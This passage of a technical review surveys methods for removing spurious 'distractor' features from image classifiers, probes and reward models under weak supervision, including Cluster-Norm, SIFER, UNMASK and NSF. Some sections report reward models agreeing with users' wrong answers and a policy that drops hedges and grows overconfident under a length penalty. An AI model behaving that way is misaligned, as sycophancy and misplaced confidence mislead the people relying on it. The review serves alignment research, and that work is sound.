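Last Layer Ensemble (LLE) is the researchers' attempt to treat several known distractors together. Augmentations can conflict, as when repainting an image makes a watermark clearer, so LLE doesn't train one classifier on all of them. It works as follows:

1. For each distractor, create training images that alter it. In UrbanCars, this means giving a car the background or object of the other class.
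2. Train a separate last layer on each kind of altered image, and another on the originals, all using the same features.
3. Train one more classifier to recognise which kind of alteration an image resembles.
4. For a new image, combine the last layers' predictions, giving more weight to those that suit it.

When the whole network is trained, the method prevents the classifier in the third step from changing the shared features, because this would train the network to detect the distractors. On ImageNet, replacing that classifier's weights with a simple average widened the watermark gap from 6.2 points to 17.8.

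On UrbanCars, LLE reduced both individual gaps to under three percentage points, and its accuracy would be about 94% if all four combinations were equally common. LLE doesn't need distractor labels for individual images, but someone has to know what each distractor is and how to alter it. The researchers chose to treat only known distractors and cited a theoretical result showing that no method can remove shortcuts without some assumption about what they are.

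The equivalent for the grader is to copy each label to rewritten versions of the answer that cover every combination of length and tone. With the two biases above, the copied labels would favour approval for 62% of correct answers and 38% of wrong ones, regardless of length and tone. A third bias, towards a feature that the rewriting did not vary, would keep its full influence.

### Later studies of images

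Other experiments support the idea that distractors compete. *MiMu* (2025) trained image models with the background, an added watermark or both as clues to the class. Models given only the background clue did worst on images with mixed-up backgrounds. Adding the watermark made models rely less on the background, which suggests that removing it would make them rely on the background more. The labels were correct, so the paper's method did not have to deal with a biased supervisor.

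Competition also makes it harder to decide which shortcut to remove first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) gave a model two artificial shortcuts and measured how easily the model could learn each one. By that measure, the first was easier to learn, but the second affected the model's predictions more, so removing only the easier one would have left the more influential one in place.

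In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) also used UrbanCars. They tested a penalty that pulls together the average activations of images that show the same type of car but differ in a distractor, and applied it to both distractors, using correct labels for each. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 82.7%, and from 74.1% to 87.5% when added to group DRO. This supports the finding that treating both distractors works, but the paper does not report the effect of treating only one.

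Their ImageNet experiment comes closer to testing transfer. They added a watermark to half the training images and penalized differences between marked and unmarked images of the same class. Accuracy on watermarked test images rose from 52.6% to 75.6%, while accuracy on four other altered versions of ImageNet changed by less than two points. Suppressing the watermark feature neither protected the model from other changes nor made it noticeably more vulnerable to them.

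### Removing one bias from a language model

Tests on language models mostly examine biases in a finished model rather than what a student learns from labels. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four remedies for stereotypes about race, gender, religion and profession in ten models with up to seven billion parameters: projecting a bias direction out of one late layer, projecting it out of the last five layers, editing the model's weights, and adding a prompt that asks for unbiased answers.

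The study measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to one that contradicts the stereotype. Reducing one kind of bias frequently changed the others, often for the worse, and sometimes made the model less coherent. The religion test had only 78 examples, so a change of a few points there means little. These results concern associations from pretraining, whereas training on weak labels would also reward a student for using whatever distractor remained.

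*One Bias After Another* shows that removing several biases at once can reduce accuracy only slightly. The paper identifies directions in the final layer of five reward models for length, position in a list and expressions of uncertainty, then projects them out. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after removing length alone, and was also 69.3% after removing all three. The paper does not report how removing one bias affected the others.

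Developers had, however, trained the newer models on data selected to remove the preference for long answers. Some of these models now preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one, and all five still penalized expressions of uncertainty. On average, accuracy fell by 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Without versions of the same models trained on unselected data, nobody can tell whether training against the preference for length made the bias against uncertainty stronger.

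Sycophancy was harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the model agreed with the user 24% to 63% of the time. Projecting out a direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as making the model less likely to agree with users who were right.

### When shorter answers become more confident

*Reward Bias Substitution* contains the clearest language-model example of one distractor growing as another shrinks. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write replies that maximized a reward model's score minus a length penalty. They did four runs without the penalty and four at each of two penalty strengths.

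| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes in both. One likely reason is that hedges add length, so a model penalized for length drops them. The experiment used a reward model rather than a weak supervisor's labels, but a student that learns to avoid long answers could also drop its hedges.

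The paper also gives a simple model of when this will happen. Suppose that a reward adds up length, confidence and quality, that only quality matters, and that confidence and quality are unrelated in the replies the model gives before training. Each has a variance of 1, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the engineer removes length from the reward, the trained model's averages change by

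confidence: −(correlation of length with confidence) / β

quality: −(correlation of length with quality) / β

Removing the reward for length also makes the model less confident if longer replies were more confident, and more confident if shorter replies were. The first change is the hoped-for one, but the paper counts both as redirected bias, so some of what it calls substitution is actually a reduction in the untreated distractor, confidence.

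The same correction to the same reward model can therefore have different effects on different language models. The researchers prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish these effects, even if it uses the true quality of every answer. An engineer has to train the language model, or at least use the reward to choose among its replies, and then measure the other distractors in the resulting replies.

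Estimating the correlations in advance may not be enough. Eight models wrote 14,375 replies to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the replies that took the person's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average. This suggests that a length penalty could increase sycophancy. But when the researchers asked for a simple verdict instead, they found no reliable link between taking the person's side and length, and sycophancy did not clearly increase in their training runs.

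### Distractors that nobody has named

In the feature-strength study, lying ranked near the bottom of 37 features. If many of the stronger features also fit the labels, an engineer might have to remove nearly all of those before a student learned truthfulness. This is an inference, since the study tested features only two at a time. Most of the 37 would not track any particular grader's approvals, which would reduce the number to remove. Still, removing the strongest distractor gives little protection if the intended concept ranks far below it.

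In the example with length and tone, the outcome depends on how strong the remaining distractors are relative to correctness. A grader could have dozens of weak biases that never outweigh correctness when its coefficient is 0.12. If harder questions reduced that coefficient to 0.02, some of those biases would outweigh it, and they would be hard to notice on easier questions, where they did no harm.

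Published tests rarely look for such effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 studies of bias removal, and none reported enough to show that one bias had been removed without another replacing it. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, but acknowledges that this cannot rule out a shift to another bias. The CAFT paper also cautions about generalizations that nobody anticipates.

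## Suppressing prominent features without naming them

An engineer who doesn't know which distractors the grader follows could suppress the most prominent features in the student's activations, guessing that these include the distractors. Or a program could search for distractors, and the engineer could then treat whatever it finds as known distractors. Both approaches have worked in experiments with correct labels, but wrong labels can make them remove the intended concept.

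### Probes that find whatever is most prominent

Much of the work on suppressing prominent features began with a probe that needs no labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS. The engineer writes each question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. The "Yes" activations and the "No" activations are then normalized separately, so that the probe cannot simply read the last word. Finally, the engineer trains a linear probe to give the two statements probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that minimize

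(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from outputting 50% every time.

The hope was that few features other than truth would behave so consistently. But *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the question can. For example, a probe has a loss of zero if it gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. A linear probe may not be able to compute that property, but the loss doesn't favor truth over the other properties the probe can compute.

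They then tested what probes learn in practice, using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and a set of film reviews. They added the word "Banana" to half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Label-free probes that had classified the reviews well now did no better than chance. Many of the CCS probes instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly, and simpler methods largely separated them too. When the added text was "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", the probes predicted Alice's opinion. CCS also agreed closely with principal component analysis, which ignores consistency, so prominence probably explains most of what CCS finds.

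### Cluster-Norm

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, try to remove such distractors without identifying them:

1. Average the activations of each statement and its negation.
2. Group the averages with a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, normalize the positive statements and the negative statements separately, to a mean of zero and a variance of one.
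4. Fit a label-free probe to the normalized activations.

It may seem odd that the random word matters at all, since it is the same in both statements and should cancel when a probe compares them. The explanation is that models also represent combinations of features. Let *y* be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let *w* be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". In a simplified version of the paper's derivation, the two statements about a review have activations

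"positive": *A* + *wW* + *yT* + *wX*

"negative": −*A* + *wW* − *yT* − *wX*

*A*, *W* and *T* are the directions for the answer word, the random word and truth. *X* is the direction for the combination of answer word and random word, so its sign changes when the answer changes. Half the difference between the statements is *A* + *yT* + *wX*. Ordinary normalization removes *A*, and a label-free probe then tends to follow the longer of *T* and *X*.

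The average of the two statements is just *wW*. Exactly one of the statements is true, so truth cancels out, and clustering can separate bananas from sheds but not positive reviews from negative ones. Within the banana cluster, *wX* is the same for every review, so normalization removes it. Normalization does not remove *yT*, which carries the intended concept, because it still varies from review to review.

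Cluster-Norm protects less well if the random word is correlated with the sentiment. If 90% of the banana reviews are positive and 90% of the shed reviews are negative, subtracting the cluster averages leaves (*y* − 0.8*w*)*T*. LEACE leaves the same quantity in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, but it needs labels for the distractor, while Cluster-Norm infers them from the clusters. If every banana review is positive and every shed review is negative, the subtraction leaves nothing, so Cluster-Norm cannot separate truth from a distractor that always agrees with it.

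### Random words and Alice's opinion

Laurito and colleagues ran their main tests on Mistral-7B, using film reviews and fitting each probe 50 times. The second probe in the table uses the direction along which the differences between paired statements vary most.

| Accuracy on sentiment | Random words, ordinary normalization | Random words, Cluster-Norm | Alice's opinion, ordinary normalization | Alice's opinion, Cluster-Norm |
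|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| First principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Logistic regression with true labels reached 0.94 in the random-word test and 0.85 in the opinion test. The random-word results also improved in the other five models. The researchers used ordinary normalization on the test data, so the probes had to work on unclustered activations.

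The opinion result is harder to interpret. With ordinary normalization, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B were near chance on sentiment, but only a few of them tracked Alice's opinion. Removing her opinion may therefore not explain the whole improvement.

Canavan and colleagues later tried Cluster-Norm on maths problems in which a professor endorses one of two solutions, and found no appreciable gain for either kind of probe. A possible reason is that the professor's answer is a different number for each problem, whereas Alice's opinion is always one of the same two words. The averages may therefore not cluster by which solution the professor prefers.

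### What a simulated character believes

Cluster-Norm also preserves unwanted features. For example, a model might represent what a believer in astrology would say about each claim. The believer accepts either a claim or its negation and rejects the other, so this feature changes sign between the two statements, just as truth does. Averaging the two statements' representations cancels it, so the clustering cannot detect it and normalization leaves it in place along with truth.

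Laurito and colleagues acknowledged this limit and tested a related problem. On claims that included common misconceptions, CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. With Cluster-Norm, the figures were 65% and 76%, so the probe's answers still depended on whose answers the model was asked to produce.

One proposed solution is to list all the features that behave like truth and work out which one is the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are few enough such features for this to work. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. They also caution that their own probes may have tracked only whether Alice's word matched the answer word, rather than what she believed.

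For weak-to-strong training, the most worrying feature of this kind is whether the grader would approve a statement. This feature is consistent across a statement and its negation, and it fits the weak labels better than truth does.

### Penalizing what a network computes easily

Other methods assume that distractors are easier to compute than the intended concept. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) gives some evidence that easy features cause trouble. When several features each predicted the label perfectly, networks relied only on the simplest, even when one feature was simple and 249 were complex.

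Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, try to remove such features during training. Their method, SIFER, attaches a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer of the main one and alternates between two steps:

- **Identify.** Both networks learn to predict the labels. The auxiliary network's gradients do not reach the main network, so it can use only features that the lower layers already compute.
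- **Erase.** Every so many batches, the auxiliary network is frozen and the lower layers of the main network are trained to make its output uniform. With two classes, this means 50% for each.

The lower layers lose the features the auxiliary network was using, so the higher layers have to predict the label from other features. Attaching the auxiliary network to a higher layer, or making it deeper, lets it erase more complex features.

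In one test, each image paired a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck. Ordinary networks again relied completely on the digit. SIFER suppressed the digit and made the vehicle easier to read from the higher layers. On photographs of people doing various activities, where the usual background never appears in the test set, SIFER beat earlier methods by 3.2% in relative terms. On photographs chosen because they fool ImageNet models, the gain was about 11%. The labels were correct in all these tests, so the problem was confounding.

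But suppose the task in the first test had been to recognize digits. The images and labels would be the same, so with the same settings SIFER would erase the digits and teach the network to recognize vehicles. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, make the same objection with coloured digits. A method that treats colour as spurious because it is simple will fail if the task is to name the colour.

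Tiwari and Shenoy recognize that the simplest feature is sometimes the best one. They therefore choose SIFER's settings by accuracy on a validation set, and the options include erasing nothing. This works if the validation labels are correct and some validation examples break the correlation. The original grader's labels match length more often than correctness, so validating on them would wrongly favour not erasing length.

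Related methods rely on when a network learns a feature instead of where it computes it. JTT, one of the methods in the UrbanCars experiment, assumes that networks learn distractors before the intended concept, as *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) points out. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that this happens in a simplified network when the distractor is common and stronger than the concept. An example's early loss then mostly reflects its distractor. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that the two learning phases sometimes overlap, which makes early mistakes less informative.

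The assumption is even less safe with weak labels. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the students often learned some of the intended concept before they fitted the supervisor's errors, so a penalty on early features would have suppressed that part of the concept.

### Having a language model propose the distractors

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to suggest specific distractors in text, rather than suppressing everything prominent. The model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. For example, a pattern might check whether a sentence contains "never". The code runs on the whole training set, and *UNMASK* keeps a pattern only if it predicts a label in one part of the data and again in another.

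A pattern can predict the label without the classifier using it, so two more checks test whether the classifier does. The first measures whether the classifier predicts the pattern's suggested label unusually often on examples where the pattern is present but suggests the wrong label. In the second, GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning, and another language model checks the edits. If the classifier's confidence in the suggested label drops after the edits, the pattern counts as a distractor that the classifier uses.

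On the sentence-pair task MultiNLI, this method found ten patterns, including shared words and negation, which researchers had already identified by hand. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, raised the odds of one label tenfold, but neither model used it. Training against the discovered patterns raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, on a test set where shared words are misleading. Erasing them with LEACE instead lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI itself by about 15 points.

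On CivilComments, the toxicity task, the discovered patterns covered six of the eight demographic identities that annotators marked, missing male and female. Using these patterns as the groups for last-layer retraining raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above what Kirichenko and colleagues reached with human-labelled groups.

The method separates distractors from concepts mainly through its editing step. In two sets of reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found many words that predicted sentiment and could test 13. None counted as a distractor, because removing one such word while preserving the review's sentiment hardly changed the prediction. The separation therefore depends on a language model that can tell whether an edit has changed the correct answer. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

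UNMASK also searched preference data without testing any reward model. In the safety category, replies with an apologetic refusal had 161 times the odds of being preferred compared with replies without one. But refusing is often the right response to a harmful request, so this correlation alone doesn't show that refusal is a distractor. The method also misses anything a line of code can't detect, which probably includes the grader's trust in a confident tone.

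### Looking for distractors in the activations

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) search a trained image classifier's activations instead of its inputs. They break the activations into a small number of concepts, such as "sea" or "feathers", each of which can only add to an activation. They then compute how the activations of each held-out image that the classifier gets wrong would have to change to correct the prediction.

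When the classifier misses a waterbird photographed on land, the bird's features are already present, so the quickest correction is often to add sea. When it mistakes a landbird over water for a waterbird, the quickest correction is to remove the sea. A concept's bias score is the average of two rates: how often the correction adds the concept in missed examples, and how often it removes the concept in false alarms. The researchers subtract every concept that scores above 0.55 whenever the classifier is used.

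This raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA, with no retraining. Subtracting the same number of random concepts gave 43.7% on Waterbirds and 45.4% on CelebA. On CelebA, the discovered concepts had more to do with hair shape and length than with gender, so a search can find a distractor worth removing that differs from the one annotators had in mind. The method needs correct class labels for the held-out images and enough mistakes to learn from.

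*Let Samples Speak* introduces NSF, a method that finds minority examples by their position in a trained network's activations. It computes the average activation for each label and flags any example that lies closer to another label's average than to its own. A waterbird on land, for instance, may lie closer to the average landbird. NSF then takes the midpoint between the flagged and unflagged examples of each class and learns to rescale the activations so that examples move towards these midpoints. Finally, it fits a new classifier to equal numbers of flagged and unflagged examples.

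The paper proves that this finds the minority examples if the distractor is strong enough. Let the intended concept have size 1 and the distractor size *B*, and let them agree in a share ρ of cases. The condition is

(2ρ − 1)*B*² > 1

If they agree in 95% of cases, *B* only has to exceed about 1.05. If the distractor is too weak, NSF flags nothing in this model and leaves the class unchanged, so it does not always treat the easiest feature as spurious. When the CelebA task was swapped, with gender as the target and hair colour as the distractor, worst-group accuracy still rose from 90.6% to 92.4%, though average accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

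| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | NSF | Last-layer retraining with known groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 84.3% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% | 73.1% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.1% | 79.5% | 70.1% |

These labels also came from the datasets, not from a weak supervisor. When random groups replaced the detected ones on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 74.0%, so it mattered which examples were flagged.

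### When the label is the mistake

The gradient method and NSF are both used to find examples where the network disagrees with the label, and both depend on the label being correct. When the labels come from a weak supervisor, the student may be right when it disagrees with them.

A student that judges correctness perfectly would disagree with 32.5% of the original grader's labels, and the grader would be wrong every time. When the grader approved a wrong answer, the student's rejection would look like a miss, and the gradient method would add the student's correctness feature to "correct" it. When the grader rejected a correct answer, the student's approval would look like a false alarm, and the method would remove that feature. Correctness would therefore get a high bias score, and the engineer would subtract the only feature that made the student better than its supervisor.

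NSF can fail in the same way, depending on what is prominent in the student's activations. Suppose they contain correctness with size 1 and length with size *B*. The average approved answer then has a correctness of 0.35 and a length of 0.55*B*, and the average rejected answer has the opposite values. An answer is closer to the approved average if

0.35*c* + 0.55*B*²*l* > 0

If *B* is above about 0.8, length determines the sign. NSF flags short answers that the grader approved and long ones it rejected, and 89% of those labels are right. Giving these examples more weight has much the same effect as balancing approvals against length, which helps.

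If *B* is below 0.8, correctness determines the sign, and NSF flags exactly the answers that the grader got wrong. Each class's midpoint then has a correctness of zero, but the approved midpoint still has a positive length and the rejected one a negative length. The rescaling would remove correctness and keep length, so NSF would do the most harm to a student whose representation was already good.

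UNMASK is less exposed, because it also tests edited examples. Its first check could still go wrong, for example when a pattern detects whether a maths answer ends with the right number. A good student would approve such answers even when the grader had rejected them for being short, and the check would record this as reliance on a distractor. The editing step should then catch the error, because removing the right number makes the answer incorrect. But this step requires a language model that can reliably identify correct answers, and such a model could have supplied the labels.

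Liu, Dong and Lei's remedy relies on the opposite assumption and keeps the examples where the student confidently agrees with the weak label. Examples where the two disagree should get more weight if most are rare examples with correct labels, and less if most are the supervisor's errors. The disagreements alone are not enough to tell which is the case.

### Why some assumption is necessary

A method that receives only images, labels and a pretrained network cannot always tell a distractor from the intended concept. For example, one person might collect the images of digits and vehicles to teach a network about digits, while another collects the same images with the same labels to teach it about vehicles. The method must treat the two cases identically because its inputs are the same, so at least one person will not get the network they wanted.

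More data would solve that problem if it included correctly labelled 0s with trucks. When label errors are systematic, even unlimited data of every kind is not enough. Suppose another grader is meant to approve long answers, but judges length imperfectly and is biased towards correct answers. This grader could produce exactly the same labels as the original one, with the same frequencies, even though length is the intended concept for this grader and the distractor for the original.

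Every method here therefore adds something that is not in the data. Cluster-Norm assumes that the concept changes sign between a statement and its negation and that the distractor shows up in their average. SIFER relies on validation labels, UNMASK on a judge of meaning, and the gradient method on correct labels for a held-out set. NSF assumes that examples out of place in their class are unusual rather than mislabelled. SHIFT uses a person's judgement of which features are relevant, and Whac-A-Mole deliberately treats only distractors that could be named. Farquhar and colleagues compare the problem to an earlier result suggesting that a network's separate underlying factors cannot be identified without supervision.

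One trusted label can replace a full list of distractors. If a label-free method has narrowed the candidates to length and correctness, a trusted label on a short correct answer is enough to choose between them. Canavan and colleagues tried something similar by training a CCS probe jointly on the hard task and on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. This and their other combinations sometimes helped, but none was reliable across their tests.

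Trusted labels can only separate features that give different answers to questions someone can check. Truth and "what a careful expert would believe" give the same answer except where careful experts are wrong, and in those cases the experts' labels would match the wrong feature. Choosing between the two requires either other evidence, such as an experiment whose result the experts did not expect, or an assumption about how the model represents its own knowledge.
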